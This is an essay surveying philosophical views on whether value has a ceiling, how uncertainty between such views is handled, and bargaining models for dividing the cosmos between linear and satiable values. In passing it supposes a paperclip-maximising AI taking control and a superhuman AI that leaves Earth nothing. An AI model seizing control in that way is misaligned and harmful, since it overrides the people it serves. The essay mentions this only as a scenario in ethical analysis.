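Tarsney has also defended a more general middle position. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks people who dislike fanaticism should prefer "permissivism" to outright rejection. On this view, a person's preferences are incomplete, so she need not rank the long shot above or below the sure thing. Without completeness, there is no guarantee that a single value function can represent her ranking.

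### Copies of a good world

A ceiling could also come from repetition. A civilisation that spreads over billions of galaxies might create much the same good things many times, and later copies might add less than the first. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, imagines a universe that runs from a Big Bang to a Big Crunch and then happens all over again, exactly as before. If one run is worth x, he considers four possible values for two runs:

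| View | Value of two identical runs |
|---|---|
| Equal value | x |
| Linear value | 2x |
| Diminishing returns | between x and 2x |
| Loss of value | less than x |

Rarity can make things more precious. If there were a billion Mona Lisas, each would presumably be worth very little, though Schwitzgebel suspects that this may only reflect how markets set prices. To argue that repetition adds value, he imagines a goldfish with a thirty-second memory swimming around a ring-shaped pool. Every lap is exactly the same, but the fish enjoys each one as if it were new. Stopping it would deprive it of something good, however many laps it had already swum. He allows that the first occurrence might be special. But if the value of each further repetition doesn't shrink towards zero, endless repetition has infinite value, so there is no ceiling.

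The goldfish already exists and wants to keep living, but nobody is disappointed if a galaxy stays empty. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people can therefore accept the claim about the goldfish and still see no value in another copy of the world. The argument is stronger against someone who values new happy lives but thinks identical ones add nothing.

Exact repetition is also unlikely to limit what a civilisation can achieve. If lives differed in only 200 yes-or-no respects, there would be more than 10⁶⁰ possible lives. Even with Bostrom's 10²⁵ simulated people around every reachable star, only about 2 × 10⁴⁶ people would exist at a time. Putting the ceiling near one solar system requires the much stronger claim that lives add little when they are merely similar to other lives.

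### How low an intuitive ceiling would be

In March 2025 Toby Tremlett hosted *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, MacAskill objected to the idea that a common-sense utopia has less than one part in 10²² of all possible value. If that were true, a 1 in 10²² chance of an ideal society around every reachable star, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. He called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

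The philosopher Tyler John asked whether the problem arose only with tiny probabilities. MacAskill replied that it also seems problematic to give up common-sense utopia for a 10 per cent chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. On a linear view, this gamble has twice the expected value of the guaranteed utopia. People's poor grasp of tiny probabilities can't explain why the gamble looks bad, and a policy of ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't rule it out. Under the Laplace distribution, Tarsney's rule requires taking the gamble once s exceeds about 12.

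Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that value could have a ceiling and still allow futures many orders of magnitude better than the present. MacAskill agreed in principle, but he thinks people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuition, which would put it "really low in cosmic scales". In his view, a common-sense utopia in our solar system would then be more than halfway to the ceiling. Mogensen also raised the axiomatic argument for a ceiling, and MacAskill accepted it. Since that argument is compatible with a ceiling at any height, the case for a low one still depends on intuitions about particular gambles.

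The table compares what several value functions imply for someone who could have common-sense utopia for certain, assuming the rest of the universe is empty.

| Value of r flourishing solar systems | Ceiling? | 10% chance of 20 solar systems | 0.001% chance of everything in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | no | accept | accept |
| √r | no | refuse | accept |
| ln(1 + r) | no | refuse | refuse |
| r/(r + 1) | yes | refuse | refuse |
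| r/(r + 10¹¹) | yes | accept | accept |

Whether one should accept the two gambles depends on how quickly value starts to level off. A logarithmic view has no ceiling but still implies that one should refuse both, so a person who would refuse them doesn't have to believe in a ceiling. A view that reaches half its ceiling only when the Milky Way is full implies that one should accept both.

Other participants questioned whether a low ceiling makes sense. John thought that a view on which 10¹² people are great but any more add nothing would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, worried that non-linear views give too much priority to the beings whose moral importance is most certain. If insects matter, for instance, so many beings count that each extra one adds little, and helping insects therefore looks less worthwhile than their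 chance of mattering would suggest. MacAskill said that views with diminishing value are also really problematic and that he wasn't excited about any positive view.

Lukas Gloor, another commenter, suggested a different reason to prefer common-sense utopia, which is that it gives existing people a future. Both gambles in the table risk the lives of everyone on Earth, so someone may refuse them out of concern for those people rather than because she thinks further solar systems add little. To separate these reasons, we can imagine the same choice for a distant galaxy that nobody will ever visit, between one flourishing solar system for certain and a 10 per cent chance of twenty. If she accepts that bet but refuses to gamble with humanity's future, her refusal is no evidence that she thinks value has a low ceiling. If she refuses both, she may think that additional solar systems add less value,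 or she may dislike risk.

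## Where a ceiling could lie: the analysis of 2025

A ceiling on value could apply to the whole universe or only to the value our civilisation adds, and suffering could count against that value in different ways. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill examine these possibilities to find which moral views let a civilisation achieve most of the possible value without using nearly all the cosmos in nearly the best way. They conclude that very few views do, and that those views have serious problems.

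### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if it rates a wide range of futures as close in value to the best feasible one, and fussy if it rates only a narrow range that way. On their scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1), a mostly-great future scores above 0.5 and a eutopia above 0.9. They count a view as fussy if mostly-great futures have a probability of, say, less than 1 per cent, assuming that humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

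A fussy view doesn't imply that a great future is unlikely. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for those arrangements.

The table shows how many stars a civilisation needs to reach each threshold on several value curves. It assumes that the best feasible future uses all 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach, that every star in use supports an equally good society, and that nobody suffers.

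| Value of r flourishing solar systems | Stars needed to score 0.5 | Stars needed to score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| r/(r + 1) | 1 | 9 |
| ln(1 + r) | about half the Milky Way | 0.7% of all stars |
| r/(r + 10¹¹) | the Milky Way | nine galaxies |
| √r | 25% of all stars | 81% |
| r/(r + 2 × 10²¹) | 33% | 82% |
| r | 50% | 90% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value levels off without a ceiling, because they think such views are less plausible and fussier than views with one. The table shows that whether they are fussier depends on which views we compare. The logarithmic curve has no ceiling but reaches 0.5 with half a galaxy, whereas the bounded curve in the fifth row needs a third of everything. With a limited number of stars, a view's fussiness depends on how early its curve bends. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, commenting on a later theory of MacAskill's, asks what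 justifies a hard ceiling rather than a logarithm. One answer is that a logarithm still allows recklessness, although the cosmos may not contain large enough payoffs for this to matter.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest a reason to distrust the feeling that a near-best future is almost within reach. People often think their lives would be close to ideal if they had one more thing, but once they have it, they see how much could still improve. People who got used to common-sense utopia might likewise notice its shortcomings, though not necessarily its small size.

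### Linear views need scale and precision

On a linear view, if a civilisation uses a share s of the resources and gets on average a fraction e of the value that the best use of them would give, it achieves s × e of the possible value. Using 70 per cent of the galaxies 70 per cent as well as possible gives 0.49, just short of mostly-great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect e to be very low unless people aim for the best use. Linear views are separable, so some arrangement of matter should produce more value per unit of resources than any other, and the ideal future would repeat it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a very long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They think the distribution of value per unit is probably fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than almost all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations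 are distributed this way.

Their evidence about experiences is weaker. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky wrote something similar about the moments of happiness that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both were probably exaggerating. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But they were comparing their own memories, and we can't infer from those memories how much better an ideal mind might feel.

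A simple model shows how a fat tail could arise. Suppose value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 99.99th percentile scores about 0.64, and only 0.6 per cent of futures score at least half of that. A view with this structure is fussy by the 1 per cent standard, even before accounting for scale. The result depends on the factors being independent. If a wise and rich society tends to do well on all of them, good futures become much more common.

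Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even someone who is unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should expect it to be fat-tailed on average. That is true of the average, but it doesn't make the target narrow. Suppose the best use is equally likely to be 1.5 times or a thousand times as good as a typical one. The expected ratio is about 500, but there is a 50 per cent chance that typical uses achieve two-thirds of the possible value if people use all the resources.

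In a footnote, Forethought suggests that a classical utilitarian might have better uses for resources than filling galaxies with happiness. She could look for a way to create infinite value, or try to cooperate with distant civilisations she can never contact, by predicting what they would do in return. She would try the most promising methods and partners first, so further resources might bring diminishing returns even though her theory of value is linear. This could reduce the share of the cosmos she needs, but her target would still be narrow, because hardly anyone would pursue such projects by accident.

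### A ceiling on the value of the universe

For Moorhouse and MacAskill, the most natural kind of ceiling applies to the universe as a whole. Suppose the value of the universe is x/(x + 1), where x is the number of flourishing solar systems it contains. If B of them exist beyond our reach and we add r more, the universe gains

r/((B + 1) × (B + r + 1)).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the curve r/(r + k) with k equal to B + 1. Other civilisations therefore move the halfway point from one solar system to B + 1 solar systems. If B is a million, the Milky Way alone still provides 99.999 per cent of what we could add. If B is far larger than the number of stars we could reach, our part of the curve is short enough to be almost straight. The convergence result for average and variable-value theories works in a similar way.

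Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a universe-wide ceiling is linear in practice and therefore fussy. Their conclusion requires other civilisations to have a far greater number of flourishing solar systems than we could ever create, which they consider very likely in a universe that may be infinite.

The slope of the curve would then be extremely small. If B is 2 × 10²³, filling every reachable galaxy would raise the value of the universe by only about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. The small slope makes no difference to someone who knows how large B is, because dividing the value of every option by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A scale that runs from extinction to the best feasible future also sets the difference between those two outcomes to 1, however small it was before.

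It matters a great deal to someone who doesn't know how large B is. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the universe is otherwise empty, and that B is 2 × 10²³ if it isn't. Our first flourishing solar system would add 0.5 in an empty universe, so that chance alone contributes 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to its expected value. This is 10¹⁶ times as much as all the reachable galaxies would add in the crowded universe. One solar system therefore provides half the expected gain from settling everything, the same share as if she were certain that nobody else existed.

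Someone who accepts a universe-wide ceiling near one solar system would treat value as nearly linear in her decisions only if she put the chance of an almost empty universe well below one in 10²⁵, and nobody has evidence that strong. If she maximises expected value, her view is therefore much more easygoing about scale than Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest. She could avoid this result by ignoring very small chances, but people willing to do that have less need of a ceiling.

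### A ceiling for each kind of experience

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill proposes a different universe-wide view, which grew out of work with Christian Tarsney. He thinks a world with many kinds of excellent life is better than an equally large world that repeats the single best life. On his view, each kind of experience has its own ceiling. An experience adds less when many very similar ones already exist, but the first of a new kind adds its full value. In a simplified version with nine kinds, he applies x/(x + 1) to the wellbeing in and around each kind and adds up the results.

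Distant civilisations then affect the value of our lives only if their experiences resemble ours. If aliens are very different from us, we might still get close to the ceilings for our own kinds of experience, however many aliens there are. But an infinite universe may already contain every kind of experience in infinite numbers, and then, on the simplest version of the view, nothing good we do adds any value. MacAskill thinks we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards using a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that another good life is always an improvement. An infinitely small improvement can break a tie, but any ordinary difference in value outweighs it.

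MacAskill expects that getting close to the overall ceiling would take trillions of trillions (about 10²⁴) of different forms of life or experience. That might not take many stars. The 10¹⁸ people who would live in common-sense utopia over a billion years would reach that number if each had a million kinds of experience that nobody else had. These numbers are guesses, but they show that on a view that values variety, a civilisation can use time instead of space.

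### A ceiling on the difference we make

A difference-making view does not depend on remote lives, because its ceiling applies only to what humanity adds. The ceiling must also be low. If getting halfway to it takes all the stars within reach, a civilisation needs a third of them for a mostly-great future, as the earlier table shows.

Forethought takes its main objection from *On the desire to make a difference* (2024), by Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill. That paper discusses people who are risk-averse about the difference they make, and a ceiling is one form of this risk aversion. Such people can prefer one option even when another stochastically dominates it in terms of how good the universe will be.

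Suppose, for example, that a region beyond our reach contains either no flourishing solar systems or ten, with equal probability. We can choose between two projects. The steady project creates ten flourishing solar systems here in either case. The variable project works only if the distant region is empty, because its success depends on the same unknown fact of physics that determines whether life arose there.

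| | Distant region is empty | Distant region has ten | Expected value of our difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady project | we add 10, total 10 | we add 10, total 20 | 0.91 |
| Variable project | we add 21, total 21 | we add 0, total 10 | 0.48 |

The steady project gives equal chances of a universe with 10 or 20 flourishing solar systems, and the variable project gives equal chances of 10 or 21. Anyone who cares only about how good the universe is should choose the variable project. Someone who puts a low ceiling on the value of the difference she makes chooses the steady one, because she wants to be sure of having contributed something. She may accept this and say that she cares about her contribution, but then her concern is hard to describe as impartial, since a good counts for more when her own side produces it.

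She must also decide whose difference counts. If humanity's descendants split into a thousand civilisations that never meet again, one ceiling could cover them all, or each could have its own. With separate ceilings, a thousand civilisations with one star each would have a thousand times the value of one such civilisation, and the total would keep growing as they divided. With a shared ceiling, the value of each civilisation's choices would again depend on remote lives, so each would need to know how the others were doing.

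### Counting the bad with the good

Even a low ceiling on our own difference can be fussy, depending on how it treats suffering. Let g be the number of flourishing solar systems we create, and b the number of equally bad ones, and let f(x) = x/(x + 1). Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two ways to combine them:

- separate aggregation applies the ceiling to goods and bads before combining them: V = f(g) − f(b)
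- joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling: V = f(g − b), where a negative balance counts as much against a future as an equal positive one counts for it

| Future | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 good solar systems | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| All stars within reach good, except 1 bad | 0.5 | nearly 1 |
| All stars within reach, 60% good and 40% bad | nearly 0 | nearly 1 |
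| A million galaxies good, a million bad | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1 good solar system | nearly 0 | 0.5 |

Separate aggregation makes a future very sensitive to suffering. Once the goods are close to their ceiling, the total is about 1/(b + 1), so a eutopia can contain at most a ninth of one bad solar system among all the stars within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill round the number of stars to 10²² and find that one bad part in 10²² is enough to stop a future from being mostly-great. The same share of $400 trillion in total world wealth would be about four millionths of a cent.

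The view is fussier still if bads have no floor, so that V = f(g) − b. Half a bad solar system then caps the value of any future at 0.5, and more than one makes even the best universe worse than extinction. This goes much further than the common view that suffering should count heavily, because no number of additional happy galaxies could make up for a second bad solar system.

Limiting how much bad things can lower total value also causes trouble. Suppose a thousand solar systems are already full of suffering and nobody is happy anywhere. On the symmetrical version, filling a million more with suffering lowers the total by only about 0.001. Creating a thousandth of a flourishing solar system, or a hundred million happy people, would make up for that loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this totally wrong. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill calls it the problem of "cheap suffering" and regards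 bad worlds as the strongest objection to his own theory. He argues that anyone who maximises expected value must choose between this problem and fanaticism about preventing suffering.

Bad things reduce value less under joint aggregation. A whole universe with one bad solar system is practically perfect, and so is one with 40 per cent of its stars full of misery. The second result counts against the view, because turning all those miserable stars into flourishing ones would end suffering across eight billion galaxies but add only about two parts in 10²¹ to the universe's value.

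Moorhouse and MacAskill object to what they call scale-tipping. If a million good galaxies and a million bad ones exactly balance, their total value equals that of extinction. Adding one solar system with a common-sense utopia raises it to 0.5, and adding nine raises it to 0.9. They find it strange that such a small change could take such a large future from worthless to excellent. A defender of the view could reply that the new solar system is good and adds just as much value when nothing else exists, but adding it leaves unchanged the two million galaxies that make up nearly all of this supposedly excellent future, and half of them are still miserable.

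Variable-value views, which multiply average wellbeing by a function of population size, avoid scale-tipping. Suppose V = a × n/(n + 1), where n is the number of solar systems and a is the average wellbeing across them, with each good system at 1 and each bad one at −1. The two million balanced galaxies then stay near zero when one solar system joins them, the universe with a single bad star scores nearly 1, and the one that is 40 per cent bad scores 0.2. These results seem more sensible than those of either kind of aggregation. But they still depend on counting only our own civilisation, because a large background population would again make the view nearly linear. A high score also requires a high average quality of life. If the best lives are a thousand times as good as ordinary happy ones, a universe of ordinary happy lives scores about 0.001, and adding more of them hardly helps. With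 a ceiling on total wellbeing, a civilisation could make up for lower quality by creating more lives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that views combining a low ceiling on the difference we make with joint aggregation are probably easygoing, but that they are only a small share of the possible views. If such a view has no floor, or a very low one, it can also favour extinction because of a small chance of a terrible future, as in MacAskill's argument against defenders of Maxipok. Forethought notes that the same reasoning could instead favour our survival if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos and would be more likely than us to fill it with suffering.

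### When we don't know which view is right

A person may give some credence to several of these views, and then she needs a way to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty with three utilitarian views to which she gives equal credence:

| | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
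| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The three values for common-sense utopia average (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53 (the essay gives 0.54). On the combined scale, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is therefore as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise, so it only just counts as mostly-great.

This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. The views themselves don't support that assumption, because each determines only the ratios between its own values. A column multiplied by a thousand would describe the same view but have a thousand times the influence on the average.

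To show how much this matters, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The safety-focused option gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of eutopia and extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If eutopia is as good as the best feasible future and dystopia as bad as the worst, the views rate the options as follows.

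| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 0.77 | −999 |

The combined result depends on the scaling. Variance scaling, which is meant to give every view equal influence, adjusts each view so that its values have the same spread over some fixed distribution of outcomes. Pairwise scaling matches two views on values they seem to share. The two views without a floor count additional suffering in proportion to its amount, so they should assign the same value to the worst future. The views with a ceiling treat all good futures alike, so they should assign the same value to the best one. Together, these two matches multiply the first column of the earlier table by 10,000 and leave the others unchanged.

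| Scaling | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction at 0, best future at 1 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Variance, with all four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance, with a 0.1% chance of the worst and the other three equally likely | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

Only the numbers within a row are comparable. Fixing the values of extinction and the best future strongly favours safety, because a 10 per cent chance of the worst future dominates the average. Pairwise scaling favours the upside-focused option by a factor of ten. Moorhouse and MacAskill used their own assumptions for variance scaling and found safety only slightly ahead. The two variance rows in the table suggest that this lead is fragile, since the choice of distribution can reverse it.

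They reject the scale that fixes the values of extinction and the best feasible future, because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the cosmos. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. Because the scale keeps that future's value at 1, the value of a single solar system falls by the same factor. Someone deciding whether to save one solar system would then have to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former influence, although neither the solar system nor her confidence in the view had changed. On a view with a low ceiling, the solar system's value would hardly change.

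Moorhouse and MacAskill regard variance and pairwise scaling as more plausible, and say that both make the gap between extinction and the best future larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. They conclude, without claiming much confidence, that when every option is better than extinction, the unbounded view should mostly determine the decision, so a person who is unsure should be fussy. In the examples above, their claim about the gap is true of variance scaling when all four outcomes are equally likely, but narrowly false with the other distribution.

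Pairwise scaling can also reintroduce tiny probabilities in the form of tiny credences. If the views agree about the value of one solar system, a credence of one in a trillion in the linear view lets that view outweigh all the others whenever most of the reachable galaxies are at stake.

Forethought mentions a reply in a footnote. Before we know what the world is like, the stakes on a linear view are highest in possible worlds where people could create far more value than they could in ours, perhaps infinitely more. If each view gets a limited amount of influence across all possible worlds, most of the linear view's influence should go to those worlds, leaving it very little in ours. This reply would make fussiness less pressing, but it requires a way to compare influence across worlds that may never exist.

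### Doubts about the scale

All the scores so far depend on gambles with extinction, which measure how good a future is compared with the best alternative. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that a low score can wrongly make a future sound barren. A future that scores 0.00001 could be far better than the world today, and its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. The low score may only mean that something much larger was possible. If astronomers found that we could reach twice as many galaxies, the future's linear score would halve, though nobody in it would be worse off.

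This weakens the thresholds' rhetorical force more than the argument itself. Someone choosing between two actions needs to know how much each would add, and a low score correctly shows that more could be added. But that is no reason to pity the people who would live in that future or to think their lives pointless.

Another participant in the thread accepts that most plausible views are fussy but questions whether we should aim for such a narrow target. If society will probably miss it, he argues, it would be better to improve institutions and moral reasoning so that we move reliably towards better futures, even if we never reach the best one. The essay's definitions are compatible with this. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the 0.5 threshold has no special significance, because going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55. A 1 in 200 chance of going from near zero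 to the best future adds half a percentage point on average, so on a linear view a reliable increase of one point is better.

The scale also leaves out people who can't rank every pair of futures. Forethought calls completeness, the assumption that every pair can be ranked, a very substantive assumption and leaves the alternatives to later work. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. Any small improvement to one of two equal options makes it better than the other, but this may not happen when the options are on a par.

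Suppose someone prefers common-sense utopia to any chance of the best future below 5 per cent, and prefers the gamble if the chance is above 80 per cent. In between, she considers them on a par. The value she assigns to common-sense utopia is then a range from 0.05 to 0.8, which includes the 0.5 threshold, so her view is neither definitely easygoing nor definitely fussy. She can still reject a 0.001 per cent chance of filling the cosmos and accept a 90 per cent chance, as many people probably would. Forethought cites work by Erik Carlson showing that some incomplete views still allow ratios of value, so value can be measurable without completeness. But the essay's conclusion that most plausible views are fussy covers only complete views, and nobody has shown that those are more plausible than incomplete ones.

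Moorhouse doesn't think that views that are not very sensitive to scale are "totally doomed". In the same thread, he describes someone who wants her own part of the cosmos to go well and the rest to be free of anything morally repugnant. She expects and accepts that other people's values will guide almost everything beyond her region. Her view gives little weight to scale but, like separate aggregation, is very strict about suffering elsewhere. Moorhouse suggests that she might get what she needs by trading with those who control the rest.

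## Dividing distant galaxies by trade: models of 2025 and 2026

People who disagree about value can divide the cosmos without first settling which theory is right. If one side wants a safe and happy home region and the other wants as many flourishing galaxies as possible, each can trade what matters little to it for what matters more. What each side gets depends on how value, by its own theory, grows with resources, and on what it could get without an agreement.

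### Exchanges between moral views

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines a moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Neither would have made their sacrifice otherwise, and both think the deal makes the world better.

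People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the two gifts would largely cancel out, both prefer to send the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

Such deals require Victoria to trust that Paul has really stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Ord thinks contracts and penalties can help assure her of the first but not the second.

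Tomasik (2013) had already applied the idea to the far future in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a race to control everything, so each expects 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the ecologists may care much more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove the 60 per cent of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least. If both sides rate that outcome at 60, both prefer it to the race.

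Neither side will accept less than it could expect from fighting, so the stronger side gets more of what it wants. Tomasik dislikes this but sees no way to avoid it.

Compromise helps most when value levels off as resources grow. Someone who only wants one immortal copy of herself has almost no chance of winning the whole cosmos, but a deal could easily give her what she wants. If value grows faster than resources, gambling is better than compromise. For example, if the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, a 50 per cent chance of all the matter in reach is worth twice as much as half of it for certain.

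### A bargain between a linear and a satiable side

Suppose a linear side and a satiable side divide the 20 billion reachable galaxies. The satiable side gets a share x, which it values at x/(x + k), where k is one millionth, so it reaches half its maximum value with 20,000 galaxies. The linear side gets the rest, which it values at 1 − x.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would have without an agreement. If failing to agree means a war that leaves both with nothing, the product is

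(1 − x) × x/(x + k).

It is greatest when

x = √(k² + k) − k,

which is close to √k when k is small. Here x is about 0.001. The linear side gets 99.9 per cent of the galaxies, and the satiable side gets 20 million, enough for about 99.9 per cent of what it wants.

Another standard rule, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could gain. In this example it picks the same x. Neither rule requires comparing units across theories, because multiplying one side's values by a thousand doesn't change the division.

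The square root favours people with modest wants. If the satiable side needs only one star to reach half its maximum, k is 5 × 10⁻²² and its share is about 45 billion stars, nearly half the number in the Milky Way.

All of this depends on the assumption that both sides lose everything without a deal. If the linear side can take every galaxy anyway, even the smallest x leaves it worse off, so it offers nothing. Most situations lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that, without a deal, the two sides would fight over everything, and that the satiable side would win with probability q. Its share under Nash's rule is then approximately

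x = √(k × (q + k)/(1 − q)) − k.

| Satiable side's chance of winning | Its share of the galaxies | How much of its maximum value it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.0009% | 90% |
| one in a million | 0.00004% | 29% |
| none | none | none |

With a 1 per cent chance of winning, the satiable side still gets nearly everything it wants. Giving up a ten-thousandth of the galaxies to remove a 1 per cent risk of losing them all is a very good trade for the linear side. A satiable side therefore needs some power, but not much. The last row is the case Yudkowsky warned about, in which a superhuman AI has no reason to leave the Earth even a little sunlight.

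### Near resources for modest wants

The bargain above assumes that all galaxies are interchangeable, but people with modest wants usually care about particular places. In *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo (2025) uses this difference to divide the cosmos. Nardo's "mundane" values, which include raising children, partying at weekends and being admired by friends, can be satisfied with a human-scale amount of resources. They give more weight to the near future and are tied to physical people and things. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, grow linearly with resources, weigh all times equally and don't depend on whether minds run on brains or computers. Mundane values are therefore best served by resources near Earth, while exotic values can be pursued in distant galaxies and the far future.

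The Milky Way preserve and the Earth-Cosmos Binary each have one boundary, but Nardo imagines many shells around the Earth. The innermost would be today's world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. In shells further out, people would live for centuries, redesign their bodies or live in simulations. The outermost shell might contain matter arranged to serve values we can't yet understand, and perhaps no conscious beings.

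A footnote gives an example in which each side values its preferred region at 100 and the other at 1. If each side starts with half of each region, its holdings are worth 50.5 to it. If they swap so that each gets all of its preferred region, each side's holdings are worth 100 to it. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both choose this complete separation.

*Stratified Utopia* gives rough probabilities for four premises:

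- resources go to the values that care about them most (75 per cent);
- when the division happens, mundane and exotic values dominate, with comparable influence (50 per cent);
- the two kinds of value still want different resources by then (45 per cent);
- the division lasts (30 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. Nardo says that more thought could easily change the estimate.

The bargaining table suggests that the second premise is stronger than necessary. People with mundane values don't need comparable influence to get most of what they want, since a small chance of winning a conflict may be enough. But the premise fails if an AI with quite different goals, such as making paperclips, takes control.

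The third premise could fail in several ways. People might tell their AIs to make as much money as possible, and the AIs might compete for distant galaxies their owners have no use for. People who want to be richer than their neighbours might never have enough, though Nardo expects them to compete mostly for scarce and expensive places near Earth. Reflection could change mundane values. Someone who comes to care about digital minds, or stops thinking of "here" and "now" as special, may start to want the distant galaxies too.

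The timing of the bargain matters for a related reason. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), people who bargained today might get most of what they want from goods whose added value falls quickly as they get more of them. Once people are very rich, they already have those goods, and the value of what they still want may rise linearly with resources, in which case a small share would no longer satisfy them.

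Persistence gets the lowest probability of the four, and distance is one reason to doubt it. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. Delegates from the edge, sent as digital copies by radio, would need 55 million years to arrive and another 55 million to return. Ignoring the expansion of space, even a trillion years would allow only about 10,000 rounds of talks. He thinks it would be easiest to divide the cosmos before the first probes leave. The factions could take separate regions, or send a jointly agreed payload everywhere so that nobody could cheat by expanding faster. But either plan requires the machines to keep their goals for billions of years while they learn and change. Forethought is more hopeful about enforcement, because superhuman AI might make contracts that nobody can break.

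### Is the division fair?

*Stratified Utopia* defends the division as fair because neither side has to make an unreasonable sacrifice. Exotic values are 99 per cent satisfied with 99 per cent of the cosmos, and mundane values might be 99 per cent satisfied with the remaining 1 per cent. The essay also proposes a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", under which nobody should mourn the loss of something when we imagine the best future. Converting the Earth into something more valuable would violate this principle, because people would mourn their homes, families and sacred places.

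A reader objected that some people's ideal worlds exclude each other. One person thinks wild nature is full of horrific suffering, while another thinks living in an environment managed by AI would be torture. Nardo replied that people who object to the suffering in nature usually care about scale, so distant galaxies matter far more to them than the Earth does. But Nardo conceded that the principle fails for contested sacred sites. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

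The same reader thought the essay reasoned backwards from an attractive future to arguments for it, and Nardo accepted the criticism. The reader also expected that a real war between value systems would end with one side taking everything. This seems a fair objection to counting war as a way to reach the division, because a side that has just won the distant galaxies may have little reason not to take the Earth too.

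Moral uncertainty gives another argument for this division, as it does for Shulman and Bostrom's, but only under some ways of handling that uncertainty. A person who acts only on the theory she finds most likely would give the entire cosmos to exotic values if she had 51 per cent credence in them.

Nardo also worries that taking 99 per cent of the stars isn't nice. In an online debate about such deals, one critic compared them to buying up the rivers and reservoirs around a village whose inhabitants don't know that a drought is coming. When the villagers need the water, they can't get it back. The critic suggested waiting until everyone understands what the stars are worth and then dividing them equitably.

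A defender of the deals replied that the villagers are ignorant of a fact, whereas indifference to scale is part of what a person values. The defender imagined two alien species, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that only wants to protect a particular teacup. The paperclip makers get the cosmos, and in return they leave a sphere of perhaps 100 light years around the home planet and promise never to take a gamble that could endanger the teacup. The defender argued that having half the universe would not help the teacup's protectors at all, and that it is patronising to forbid them to trade.

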